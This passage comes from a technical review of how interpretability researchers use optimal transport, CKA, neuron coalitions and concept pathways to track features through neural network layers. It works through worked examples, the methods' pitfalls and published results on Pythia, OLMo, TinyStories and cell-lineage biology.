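We would expect a negative correlation in the first column, since one measure is a distance and the other a similarity. The two measures agree fairly well in Pythia but much less in OLMo. In the two larger models, CKA follows the order of the layers more closely than the Gromov-Wasserstein distance does. This might be because matching the passages freely hides real differences, or because the solver stopped at poor transport plans. The averages may also be unreliable in Llama, where the first token's vector can be around 310 times as long as those of other tokens. We can't tell from the pilot which of these explanations hold.

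Gahtan and colleagues kept CKA as their main measure because they could calculate a baseline for it. If every layer added an equally large update, unrelated to all the others, the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ would be $i/j$ for $i < j$. Layers 20 and 21 would then have a CKA of 0.95 just because the stream at layer 21 contains everything in the stream at layer 20. The team knows of no similar formula for the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, so it is hard to tell whether a given value is large or small.

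In the sixteen models studied, adjacent layers have an average CKA of 0.86 to 0.99. This does not support comparing decoder directions between neighbouring layers, because a layer that rotated the whole stream would have a CKA of 1 with the layer before it, even though the rotation could make every decoder cosine between them meaningless.

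## When a plan shows a concept splitting, merging, appearing or vanishing

Given the masses and costs, the solver returns a table. A row with several large entries may indicate that a concept has split, but a change in the masses, entropic regularisation, or two SAEs dividing the same activity differently can also produce this pattern.

### Reading each link from both ends

Every entry of a plan gives two fractions. The transported fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the sender's fraction, and $P_{jk}/b_k$ is the receiver's fraction, the share of the later item's mass that comes from $j$. The ratio of the two masses connects them:

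$$\frac{P_{jk}}{b_k} = \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j}{b_k}$$

A split or a merge needs both fractions to define it. A concept group splits if at least two later groups each receive a sizeable share of its mass and get most of their own mass from it. Several groups merge if each sends most of its mass to the same later group and supplies a sizeable share of that group's mass. For a single link, this gives:

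| Sender's fraction | Receiver's fraction | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The concept continues |
| Partial | High | One branch of a split |
| High | Partial | One branch of a merge |
| Partial | Partial | A regrouping, or no clear correspondence |

The sender's fraction alone can mislead. Suppose "animals" has a mass of 0.10 and sends half of it to "pets", which has a mass of 0.05, and half to "nouns", which has a mass of 0.50. The sender's fractions are both 50%, which looks like an even split, but the receiver's fractions are 100% for "pets" and 10% for "nouns". So "pets" is a branch of "animals", while "nouns" is a much larger group that absorbed part of it. The mathematics doesn't determine the cutoffs for "sizeable" or "most", so the researcher has to choose them.

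In the pair of family-word latents from Suvorikova and colleagues mentioned earlier, latent 21 sends 98.75% of its mass to latent 13, which makes up 54.76% of latent 13's mass. Latent 13 must therefore have 1.8 times the mass of latent 21. Even if latent 21 had sent everything, it could have supplied only 55.5% of latent 13's mass, so the rest had to come from other latents, however little they resembled latent 13.

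Family words account for 81% of latent 21's energy and 54% of latent 13's, so latent 13 seems broader. The two SAEs take activations from the same layer of TinyStories-1M and differ only in their initial weights, so nothing merged inside the network. If the same link appeared between two layers, we would probably interpret it as one branch of a merge.

### A model of a clean split

Suvorikova and colleagues use a simple model to show what the fractions mean when a split is real. One SAE has a latent with activation $z$. In the other SAE, several latents share its decoder direction and divide its inputs among themselves, so that exactly one of them fires on each input, with the full activation $z$. If the original latent has energy $m$ and part $i$ has energy $m_i$, the plan sends a fraction $m_i/m$ to part $i$. The activation similarity between the original and that part is

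$$\rho_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If "pets" takes 60% of the energy of "animals" and "wild animals" 40%, their similarities to "animals" are 0.77 and 0.63, and the activation costs are 0.45 and 0.74. A part with only 1% of the energy has a similarity of 0.1 and a cost of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. A genuine part can therefore look almost unrelated to the latent it came from just because it is small.

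This model has only one source, so every part must get its mass from it. Any table of costs, even a random one, would therefore produce the same fractions. A researcher can use the result to interpret the fractions of a known split, but it doesn't show that the solver would find a split among thousands of latents.

The nested case described earlier allows many original latents, as long as no two fire on the same input, and the exact plan still assigns each part to its own parent. The transport cost from the parent is lower than from any other source by $2\sqrt{m_i/m}$, which is 1.55 for a part with 60% of the parent's energy but only 0.2 for a part with 1%. In a real dictionary, where latents do overlap, any latent with a similarity above 0.1 to the 1% part would have a lower cost than its true parent.

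### A model of absorption

Absorption complicates the picture because it resembles a split and a merge at once. In the earlier example, one SAE has latents for "birds" and "penguins", while the other has a latent for birds other than penguins and a combined latent for penguin texts. In the general model, $\varphi$ is the share of the general latent's energy that lies on inputs where the specific one also fires. With the general latent in the first row and the combined latent in the second column, the exact plan is

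$$P = \begin{pmatrix} (1-\varphi)\,a_{\text{gen}} & \varphi\, a_{\text{gen}} \\ 0 & a_{\text{sp}} \end{pmatrix}$$

In the example, $\varphi$ is 0.5. No other plan is optimal, because sending some of "penguins" to "birds other than penguins" would pair latents that never fire together. This would add 2 to the total cost for every unit of mass. Using the unnormalised energies from before, the links are:

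| Link | Mass | Sender's fraction | Receiver's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds → birds other than penguins | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| birds → combined | 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| penguins → combined | 0.125 | 100% | 20% |

By the criteria above, "birds" splits in two, and the link from "penguins" looks like one branch of a merge. Yet the two SAEs reconstruct exactly the same vectors and differ only in how they divide the reconstruction among their features.

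SAE training can favour the absorbed version because a common training objective adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. If "penguins" fires at 1 and "birds" at 2 on a penguin text, the separate latents have activations that sum to 3. The combined latent makes the same contribution with an activation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that in this model the combined version has the lower penalty whatever the ratio between the two activations. The combined version also uses one active latent instead of two.

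Like the split model, this result comes from a restricted problem with only two latents on each side. It assumes that the general and specific latents fire in a fixed ratio wherever they overlap, and that $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. In a full dictionary, latents for "Antarctica" or "animals" might take some of the combined latent's mass, and the entry in the plan would then no longer equal $\varphi$. Like the energies, $\varphi$ also depends on the text.

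### False splits from changed masses

Suppose "animals" and "places" each have a mass of 0.5 in one layer, and masses of 0.3 and 0.7 in the next. The cost is 0 between groups of the same name and 1 between different groups. Neither group has changed what it responds to. The optimal balanced plan is:

| | animals | places | row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| places | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
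| column sum | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

"Animals" sends 40% of its mass to "places" because its old counterpart has too little mass to receive it. The lower bound on stray mass given earlier yields this amount from the masses alone, as half the sum of 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.2. A researcher can therefore calculate at least how much mass must cross before running the solver.

The receiver's fraction helps here. "Animals" supplies only 29% of the later "places" group, so the link fails the test for a branch of a split. But the fraction no longer helps if the surplus goes to a small group. Suppose the next layer instead has "animals" with 0.3, "places" with 0.5 and a new group, "recipes", with 0.2. The transport cost from either earlier group to "recipes" is 1. The optimal plan now sends 0.3 of "animals" to the later "animals" and 0.2 to "recipes". Both of these groups get all of their mass from the earlier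 "animals", so it looks like a clear split into 60% and 40%.

The problem is visible only in the costs, which are 0 for one link and 1 for the other. A test for splits should therefore also use the cost of each link. Suvorikova and colleagues define a suitable measure, the fraction of a latent's mass that goes to counterparts with a cost of at most $\delta$. For "animals", this is 60% for any $\delta$ below 1. But a low $\delta$ also excludes the small parts of real splits. To include a part with 1% of its parent's energy, $\delta$ must be at least 1.8.

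The masses can also change with the text, even when the model and the SAEs stay fixed. Suvorikova and colleagues compared transported fractions on stories about animals and stories about families. For the TinyStories-1M SAEs, they found a significant difference in 91 of 120 tests after correcting for multiple tests. In six other combinations of model and dictionary size, the count ranged from 55 to 73 out of 120. A claim that a concept splits 60/40 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text used to measure the split.

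Rare documents can have a large effect because energy squares the activation. Suppose one earlier latent must divide its mass between two later ones. One always fires at 1. The other also fires at 1, except on 0.5% of documents, where it fires at 21. The true fraction for the steady latent is 24%, but any sample without the rare documents gives 50%, and a sample of 64 misses them 73% of the time. Confidence intervals don't solve this. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues with the same rarity, 145 of 200 samples of 64 documents contained no rare document, and the joint 95% intervals failed in all 145.

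### False splits from regularisation

Entropic regularisation spreads mass even when the masses match. Take two items with a mass of 0.5 in both layers, and the same costs of 0 and 1. By symmetry, each row of the plan is proportional to the row of Sinkhorn's table $K$, which has 1 for the correct counterpart and $q = e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ for the wrong one. The fraction that leaks to the wrong item is

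$$\frac{q}{1+q}$$

This is 3.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The leak grows with the number of items, because each of $n$ items of equal mass has $n-1$ wrong counterparts and the fraction becomes $(n-1)q/(1+(n-1)q)$. For 200 concept groups, the leak is 88% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ but only 0.9% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so a value of $\varepsilon$ that causes little leakage in a small example can ruin a larger plan.

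One way to measure the effect in practice is to compare an SAE with itself. The exact plan sends each latent to its own copy, so any mass that goes elsewhere comes from the smoothing. The results of Suvorikova and colleagues show the share of mass that reaches the correct copy:

| Model | Latents | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 64 | 99.8% | 69% |
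| TinyStories-33M | 3,072 | 76% | 36% |
| TinyStories-33M | 6,144 | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 81% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small | 6,144 | 77% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 29% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | 6,144 | 28% | 15% |

In Pythia, the plan between two identical dictionaries sends more than 70% of the mass to the wrong latent even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some of that mass may reach latents that fire on almost the same tokens. If those latents belong to the same concept group, adding up the entries by group would remove part of the error. But a researcher who read individual rows would see false splits throughout the plan.

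A plan between layers can be diffuse even when the self-comparison is clean. In a self-comparison, the correct link has zero cost, so it stands out. Between different dictionaries, the best link often has only a slightly lower cost than the alternatives, so the same $\varepsilon$ spreads the mass further. For plans between differently seeded TinyStories-1M SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues report the spread of an average row as the equivalent number of equal shares. This rises from 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ to 5.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, although the self-comparison hardly changes over that range.

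### False splits from the dictionaries

At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, smoothing moves almost no mass when an SAE is compared with itself. Yet between two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer with different seeds, the largest links in each row together carry only 67% of the total mass. Much of this spread probably reflects real differences between the dictionaries, and it would look like splitting if the two SAEs came from neighbouring layers.

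Earlier work found similar differences. Leask and colleagues (2025) matched latents between SAEs of different sizes by decoder cosine and found no canonical set of units, according to Suvorikova and colleagues' summary. In dictionary splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary of the same layer. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

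Neither effect requires the network's representation to change between layers. Suppose the SAE at layer 5 has an "animals" latent and the SAE at layer 6 has "pets" and "wild animals" latents. The network may have begun to represent the two kinds of animal separately at layer 6, or it may have represented them the same way at both layers while the layer 5 SAE learned one broad latent and the layer 6 SAE learned two narrow ones. The masses, the transport costs and the plan can be identical in both cases.

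Using dictionaries of equal size doesn't remove the ambiguity, because different seeds alone can cause it. A better control is to train several SAEs at layer 5, including some with the size and sparsity of the layer 6 SAE, and compute plans between them. If "animals" often splits into "pets" and "wild animals" within layer 5, depth isn't needed to explain the split between layers. If the narrow latents appear in nearly all of the layer 6 SAEs and almost none of the layer 5 ones, a change between the layers is more plausible.

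Even then, a split would mean only that the network now represents the distinction between pets and wild animals in a way that an SAE picks up as separate latents. The information needed to tell them apart must already be present in some form at layer 5, because the stream at layer 6 depends on the activations at layer 5.

### Leaving mass unmatched

Unbalanced transport addresses the false splits that come from changed masses. The simplest version charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every unit of mass left unmatched on either side:

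$$\min_{P \geq 0} \sum_{j,k} C_{jk} P_{jk} + \lambda \sum_j \Big(a_j - \sum_k P_{jk}\Big) + \lambda \sum_k \Big(b_k - \sum_j P_{jk}\Big)$$

No row or column of the plan may sum to more than its mass. Moving a unit of mass from $j$ to $k$ adds $C_{jk}$ to the objective but avoids two penalties of $\lambda$, one at $j$ and one at $k$. A link therefore lowers the objective only if $C_{jk} < 2\lambda$.

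In the example where "animals" falls from 0.5 to 0.3, moving the surplus of 0.2 to "places" adds 0.2 to the objective. Leaving it unmatched adds $0.2\lambda$ for the earlier layer and another $0.2\lambda$ for the later one, where "places" then has 0.2 without a source. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the optimal plan leaves the surplus unmatched, and the false split disappears. In the version with "recipes", the same $\lambda$ leaves all of "recipes" unmatched, which correctly marks it as new.

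The Kullback–Leibler penalties introduced earlier allow a group to receive too much mass as well as too little, so the shortfall in a row understates how much of the concept's mass has no counterpart. With equal strengths $\tau$ on both sides and no entropy term, the plan for the original example sends nothing from "animals" to "places" as long as $\tau$ is below about 2.4. It matches a mass of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.39$ between the two "animals" groups, although the later group has only 0.3. The shortfall is therefore 23% of the earlier group's mass, compared with 40% under the fixed penalty.

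Unbalanced transport doesn't fix the other two sources of false splits. An entropy term still spreads mass among links with low enough transport costs, and the links between a broad latent and its narrower versions have low costs whether the split comes from the network or from the SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that unbalanced plans are stable under small errors in the costs, but their experiments use balanced plans.

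### How the price defines appearing and vanishing

With a fixed penalty for unmatched mass, a natural rule is that a concept vanishes if nearly all of its mass in the earlier layer is unmatched, and appears if nearly all of its mass in the later layer is unmatched. A smaller unmatched share is ambiguous. In the example, 40% of "animals" is unmatched because the concept's share of the layer's energy fell, not because it partly vanished. The share may have fallen only because "places" grew. Comparing the energies before normalisation can help show whether this happened, although they tend to grow with depth.

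The price determines which concepts pass this test. With the activation cost, the condition $C_{jk} < 2\lambda$ becomes $\rho_{jk} > 1 - \lambda$, so choosing $\lambda$ is the same as choosing a minimum similarity. In the model of a clean split, where similarity depends on the size of the part, a part keeps its link to the original only if its share of the energy is greater than $(1-\lambda)^2$:

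| Part's share of the energy | Similarity | Cost | Price above which the link survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

At $\lambda = 0.4$, an even split into two stays visible, but an even split into four looks as if the original concept vanished and four new ones appeared.

Raising the penalty restores these links but also allows false ones. Two latents that fire on every token and vary independently can have a similarity of 0.8, as in an earlier example, so any penalty above 0.2 allows a link between them. With this cost function, no single penalty both keeps the even two-way split and excludes this pair.

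It therefore makes sense to compute the plan with several penalties for leaving a concept unmatched, and to report the penalty at which each concept loses its match. A concept that stays unmatched even when the penalty is high is a stronger candidate for a new one than a concept that loses its match only when the penalty is low. Even a strong candidate may not be new to the network, because the earlier SAE might have failed to learn a latent for it, or attention might have carried it over from another token, which a token-by-token comparison would miss.

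Concepts can appear but not vanish under a one-sided relaxation like the one in *PLOT*, because the plan must transport all of the earlier layer's mass but may leave some of the later layer's mass unmatched.

### Neuron coalitions

Other methods classify changes between layers without computing a transport plan. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) follow groups of neurons through language models in *Hedonic Neurons*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to score pairs of search queries and documents, training only small updates to the MLP modules in layers 7 to 14. One task was to judge relevance, and the other two were to compute simple statistics, such as the share of query words that occur in the document.

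Within each layer, they looked for "coalitions", groups of neurons whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They used two scores for pairs of neurons. One combines correlated activity with dissimilar output weights. The other estimates the difference between the effect of undoing the fine-tuning of both neurons together and the sum of the effects of undoing it for each alone. They then grouped neurons with their highest-scoring partners, using an algorithm from hedonic game theory, which studies how individuals form groups according to their preferences.

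To link the layers, Chowdhury and colleagues compute an "interaction mass" for every pair of coalitions from the absolute input weights of the later layer and the average activity of the earlier neurons. They then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total. For each match, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the earlier coalition's output that goes to the later one, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the later coalition's input that comes from the earlier one. These are close relatives of the sender's and receiver's fractions, although they measure influence where a transport plan measures similarity. The rules are also similar:

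| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Persists |
| Low | High | Splits |
| High | Low | Merges |
| Low | Low | Disappears |

"High" means at least 0.7 and "low" means at most 0.1. Across the three models, three tasks and seven steps between layers, 47–78% of coalitions disappeared at the next layer and 17–51% split. Only 1–12% persisted, and at most 0.5% merged. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that these MLP layers mostly filter and refine features, and rarely combine them. They describe the tracking as exploratory.

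Three problems justify that caution. One-to-one matching has the same limits for coalitions as for latents. If three coalitions merge, at most one gets the correct match, and the others may count as having disappeared. To count as persisting or merging, a coalition needs a high $\alpha$, meaning that one later coalition receives most of its output. This may be rare just because many later neurons read from the same residual stream. The cutoffs also leave a gap between 0.1 and 0.7, yet the four categories add up to 100% at every step.

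The published formula also uses column $p$ of the later layer's input matrix as the weight from neuron $p$ of the earlier layer, but the columns of this matrix correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, and there are fewer coordinates than neurons. A neuron writes to many coordinates through its output weights, so the direct connection from neuron $p$ to neuron $q$ should be the inner product of $p$'s output weights with $q$'s input weights. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the interaction masses don't measure the connections between coalitions. Even a corrected formula would wrongly count contributions that cancel each other if it used absolute weights.

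"Disappears" also overstates what the method measures, which is a weak link to the next layer. Chowdhury and colleagues note that residual connections let neurons influence all deeper layers, so their method probably underestimates long-range effects. A coalition might write a feature to the residual stream at layer 8 that no MLP uses until layer 12. The coalition would then be classed as disappearing at layer 9, even though a transport plan between SAEs of the residual stream could still match the feature to one at that layer.

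The evidence for the coalitions themselves is better. When the researchers undid the fine-tuning of one coalition, performance on new data fell by 0.10–0.17 with their stronger scoring method, compared with 0.02–0.04 for groups from ordinary clustering. This supports their way of forming groups within a layer but doesn't test the links between layers.

### Pathways between named concepts

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with concepts that people had named in advance. They trained two small convolutional networks, image classifiers whose layers consist of pattern-detecting filters. One has three layers and classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. Its 21 concepts range from strokes to local shapes to whole digits. The other has five layers and separates carnivores from herbivores, with 49 concepts that range from colours and textures to animal names.

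Their method works as follows:

1. For each filter, generate an image of the pattern that it captures, and overlay this on every input.
2. Run the altered inputs through the network. An attention module then gives each concept a score for that filter on each input.
3. For each pair of filters in adjacent layers, compute the absolute rank correlation between every concept's scores at one filter and every concept's scores at the other, across inputs.
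4. Divide each row of this table by its sum. The result is a "concept transition matrix", in which the entries of each row add up to one.

The rows resemble transported fractions, and Mu and colleagues also multiply the matrices to follow concepts over several layers. But the column sums aren't fixed, so any number of concepts can send most of their weight to the same successor. Every row adds up to one even if all the correlations are weak, so a concept can't vanish. The method also can't show a concept persisting, because it leaves out links from a concept to itself when it extracts pathways.

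In the digit network, "vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". In the animal network, "black" and "furry" lead to body parts such as "tail" and "claw", then to traits such as "muscle" and "fast", and finally to "seal". In both networks, high-level concepts carry more of the weight in deeper layers. Mu and colleagues classify pathways by whether they run from simpler to more complex concepts, the other way, or both. Pathways that run both ways were the most common in the digit network.

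These pathways differ from the splits and merges described above. Two strokes may help the network recognise a corner, but they don't become the same concept as the corner. A transport plan with an activation cost is used to find which later item is most like an earlier one, while a pathway is meant to show which concepts contribute to which others.

The correlations are also weak evidence that one concept contributes to another. All the scores come from the same set of images, so concepts that often appear in the same images will correlate whether or not one helps produce the other. Because the attention scores for each input add up to one, a rise in one concept's score must lower others. The method takes absolute values, so it can count the resulting negative correlations as transitions.

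Mu and colleagues tested the pathways by removing the weights between the filters that the pathways connect. In the digit network, accuracy fell from 99.6% to around 50%, which is chance level, after they removed about 30% of the connections. When they instead removed connections without pathways, accuracy was still around 60% with nearly 95% of them gone. So the method seems to find connections that matter for digits.

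The result for animals is harder to interpret. Removing pathways reduced accuracy from 83.9% to as low as 40%, while the other pruning methods reduced it to about 60%. Mu and colleagues take a score worse than guessing as a sign that pruning disrupted essential semantic structure. But the two classes make up about 60% and 40% of the images, so a broken network that gave every image the same answer would also score about 60% or 40%, depending on the answer.

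## Whether the cheapest plan is the one the network follows

Once a researcher has set the masses and costs, computing the plan doesn't use the layer's weights. The layer applies a specific function to its inputs, and ordinary training does not reward it for moving tokens' vectors at low transport cost. So the optimal plan may differ from what the network does, even with sensible masses and costs and no smoothing.

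The cheapest plan can differ from what the network does even with only two tokens. Suppose a layer moves one token from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. The same two positions are occupied before and after, so the cheapest plan leaves all the mass in place at a cost of 0. But each token has moved a distance of 1, so the true mean squared move is 1. No solver can recover the swap from the positions alone, because a layer that did nothing would leave the same positions occupied. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which means that two different processes produce the same data, so more data of the same kind can't tell them apart.

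If the tokens' vectors form a perfectly round cloud, a layer can also rotate the cloud by 90 degrees. Nearly every token moves a long way, but the cloud looks the same afterwards, so the transport cost is again 0.

Yann Brenier proved that, under mild conditions, the optimal map for squared distance is the gradient of a convex function, which a real layer need not be. On a line, this means that tokens never change order, which rules out the swap. If a layer multiplies every vector by a matrix, its map is optimal only when the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Such a layer can stretch or shrink the cloud along perpendicular axes but can't rotate it.

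How much this question matters depends on what is being matched. The same token passes through both layers, so researchers can record where its vector starts and ends. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) follows prompts through three language models this way, without a transport plan. With these records, researchers can test whether the network moves token vectors optimally. Latents from separately trained dictionaries have no such record, so nobody has observed the pairing that the plan gives.

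### Testing the hypothesis on tokens

Quemy (2026) ran this test in *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* on two small language models, Pythia-160m (12 layers) and Pythia-410m (24 layers). Most measurements use one point per token type, the average of its vectors over all its occurrences in a collection of text. For Pythia-160m, 242,015 positions in Wikipedia articles gave 25,268 such averages. Quemy also tested the vectors of individual occurrences, called raw states.

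The first question is whether the network pays the lowest possible price. Let $d_i$ be the move of token $i$ and $\bar{d}$ the average move. A shift of the whole cloud in one direction is always optimal, so Quemy separates its cost, $A = \|\bar{d}\|^2$, from the cost of the token-specific moves, $P = \mathbb{E}\|d_i - \bar{d}\|^2$. The efficiency of the token-specific part is

$$\bar{e} = \frac{W_2^2}{P}$$

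where $W_2^2$ is the optimal cost between the two clouds after centring each on its own mean. It is 1 if the network's pairing is the cheapest and 0 in the swap. The efficiency of the whole move is $(A + \bar{e}P)/(A + P)$, which can hide a lot. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, $A$ is about 99 times $P$ in the space that Quemy used for the test. The overall efficiency there would be 0.99 even if $\bar{e}$ were zero.

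To estimate $W_2^2$, Quemy drew 4,000 tokens at one layer and a separate 4,000 at the next, and solved the assignment between them exactly. Using the same tokens on both sides would make the test too easy. If every token moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, each one ends up closer to its own starting point than to any other token's, so the true pairing is optimal. Neighbours in a small sample lie far apart, so even a layer that slightly rotated the cloud of tokens could pass the test.

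Separate samples create another problem, because two samples of the same cloud don't coincide and the transport cost between them is above zero. Quemy measured this sampling floor by matching two samples of the same layer, and subtracted it. Quemy counted a transition as unresolved if the floor exceeded 30% of the transport cost. Because of this floor, the test also uses principal component analysis to reduce Pythia-160m's 768 dimensions to 16. The sampling error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ tokens in $d$ dimensions, so halving it takes about 65,000 times as many tokens in 16 dimensions and is infeasible in 768.

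To calibrate the procedure, Quemy ran it on moves that are optimal by construction, such as a uniform expansion of the cloud. These can score slightly above or below 1 because of the sampling correction.

### Cost and direction

The second question is whether each token goes where the optimal plan would send it. Quemy compared the coordinates of the actual and the optimal moves by rank correlation, after removing the common shift. A shuffled pairing scored at most 0.16. These are the results for Pythia-160m:

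| Transition | Efficiency | Score of an optimal move | Agreement, averages per token type | Agreement, raw states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 11 to 12 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| The other eight | unresolved | – | 0.38–0.62 | 0.26–0.48 |

At the last transition, the actual and optimal moves point in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.95, but the network's transport cost is still somewhat higher than the optimum. An efficiency of 0.86 means that the optimal pairing would lower the cost by 14%, and a separate lower bound on the efficiency, 0.73, allows for a reduction of up to 27%. (Quemy describes the network's cost as 14–27% above the optimum, but it is 16–37% above.) Pythia-410m also has high agreement at its last transition, 0.88, with no measurable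 excess cost.

The first transition is more instructive for anyone reading a transport plan. Its cost is within 6% of the optimum by the lower bound, yet the tokens' moves agree only weakly with the optimal ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer spreads two tokens from −0.01 and 0.01 to −1 and 1. The cost per token is 0.98 if they stay in order and 1.02 if they cross, so a network that crossed them would have an efficiency of 0.96 while moving each token in the direction opposite to the optimal one. When a layer spreads out a tight cluster, the cost carries almost no information about which token goes where. Quemy doesn't establish whether this happens in Pythia's first layer.

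For raw states, optimal transport also cannot determine which occurrence of a token goes to which destination in the first transition. After the first layer, the vectors for "bank" differ because their contexts differ. But layer 0 holds only the embedding of the current token, so every occurrence of "bank" starts from the same vector, and swapping the destinations of two occurrences doesn't change the total transport cost.

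In the middle layers, the tokens' own moves are too small, compared with the gaps between sampled tokens, for most transitions to be resolved on cost. Only two of the ten transitions between the first and the last could be resolved, and in Pythia-410m only five of all 24 could. The agreement scores there are also hard to interpret. A shuffled pairing gives a lower reference point, but Quemy doesn't report the score an optimal move would get with the same sampling noise, which would give an upper one. A score of 0.5 might therefore mean that the network departs from the optimal plan or that the sample is too coarse.

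Quemy avoided the resolution problem by treating several layers as one block. The block from layer 3 to layer 9 of Pythia-160m has an efficiency of 0.97, compared with 0.95 for an optimal move. The block from layer 4 to layer 20 of Pythia-410m has an efficiency of 0.96, compared with 1.03 for an optimal move. These results don't show that the layers inside a block are efficient. For example, if two consecutive layers each swap the same two tokens, both tokens end up where they started, so the block moves nothing even though each layer has an efficiency of zero.

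### Learned or built in

A trained last layer might agree with optimal transport only because it stretches the whole cloud. Quemy tested this by fitting the best linear optimal map, computed from the means and covariances of the two clouds. In Pythia-160m, this map explains only 39% of the last layer's token-specific move, and the remainder agrees with the exact optimal plan with a rank correlation of 0.83. In Pythia-410m, the map explains 90% and the remainder is too small to resolve, so only the smaller model provides evidence that the layer does more than stretch the cloud.

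Quemy also compared an untrained copy of Pythia-160m with a partly trained and a fully trained one, all on the same 5,000 documents:

| Transition | Untrained | After 4,000 steps | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 11 to 12 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

At the first transition, agreement fell from 0.52 in the untrained model to 0.37 in the trained one. Training therefore doesn't increase agreement with the optimal plan at every layer.

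Quemy's explanation of the untrained score of 0.64 is not quite satisfactory. A linear map explains 97% of the untrained last layer's move, and Quemy notes that a linear map agrees with optimal transport by construction, but this is true only of linear maps without rotation. If the untrained move is of that kind, it is already almost optimal and should score close to the maximum. The 0.64 might then mostly reflect sampling noise, and part of the rise to 0.86 might come from moves that are easier to measure. The same doubt applies to the much larger increase between layers 10 and 11.

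Averaging over contexts raises the agreement, as the lower scores for raw states show. The projection keeps 65% of the token-specific movement at the last transition of Pythia-160m but only 30% at the first, so the test does not cover most of what the first layer does to individual tokens. Both models are small and come from one family, and Quemy leaves open whether larger models would behave the same way.

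### From tokens to feature groups

Quemy's result gives some support for using squared distance to match token vectors across the last layer of these two models, but it doesn't extend to plans between features. The test compares one pairing with another, which suits tokens because each has one starting point and one destination and can't split or merge. A concept group that divides has no single destination to compare with. The masses and costs also differ. Each token in the sample counts equally, while a plan between latents may weight them by energy and compare their decoder directions or activations.

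The token at position 12 is by definition the same token at both layers, even if its vector changes, but latents have no such identity across layers. The choice of cost function defines what counts as the same concept, so a transport plan between features can be correct only relative to that choice.

Pythia's first layer does add a measured case to the earlier warning about low transport costs, because there the true destinations are on record.

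Feature plans have one advantage over plans between clouds in that an activation cost builds the network's true pairing of tokens into the cost table. This is why the activation cost worked for the layer that swapped two coordinates in the earlier example. A plan based on decoder directions alone lacks that pairing, much like a solver that receives only the two clouds.

### What biologists learned from cell lineages

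Biologists who link cell populations by transport faced this problem first, because sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so it can't be measured again. Schiebinger, Cleary and colleagues introduced a method called Waddington-OT in *Optimal-Transport Analysis of Single-Cell Gene Expression Identifies Developmental Trajectories in Reprogramming* (2019). They collected 315,000 expression profiles, sampled at half-day intervals over 18 days while cells reprogrammed towards a stem-cell state, and linked successive samples by transport. Because some cells divide faster than others, the method adjusts the masses using estimates of growth.

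The plans showed cells gradually taking one of two routes, one to a final stromal (connective-tissue) state and the other to stem-like, neural and extra-embryonic populations. According to *Gateway analysis reveals transient molecular programs at cell-fate transitions* (2026), the share of cells on the path to stem cells fell from about 40% on day 8.5 to between 1% and 10% by days 10–11, depending on the growth medium. Schiebinger and colleagues also used the analysis to predict which molecules influence a cell's fate, and experiments confirmed that two of them, Obox6 and GDF9, make reprogramming more efficient.

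The case for using transport here rests on a physical model that has no obvious equivalent in a network. Forrow and Schiebinger (2021), in *LineageOT is a unified framework for lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, trace it to a discovery by Erwin Schrödinger: for particles that diffuse at random, entropically regularised transport gives the most likely pairing between an early and a late sample. The chance that a diffusing particle travels from $x$ to $y$ in time $t$ is proportional to

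$$e^{-\|x - y\|^2 / (2\sigma^2 t)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance it gains in each direction per unit of time. This is the table $K$ of the Sinkhorn algorithm, with squared distance as the cost and $\varepsilon = 2\sigma^2 t$. For cells, then, $\varepsilon$ stands for the amount of random movement between two samples, and biologists can try to estimate it. A layer doesn't scatter its tokens at random, so $\varepsilon$ has no such meaning between layers, and a researcher has to justify it on other grounds.

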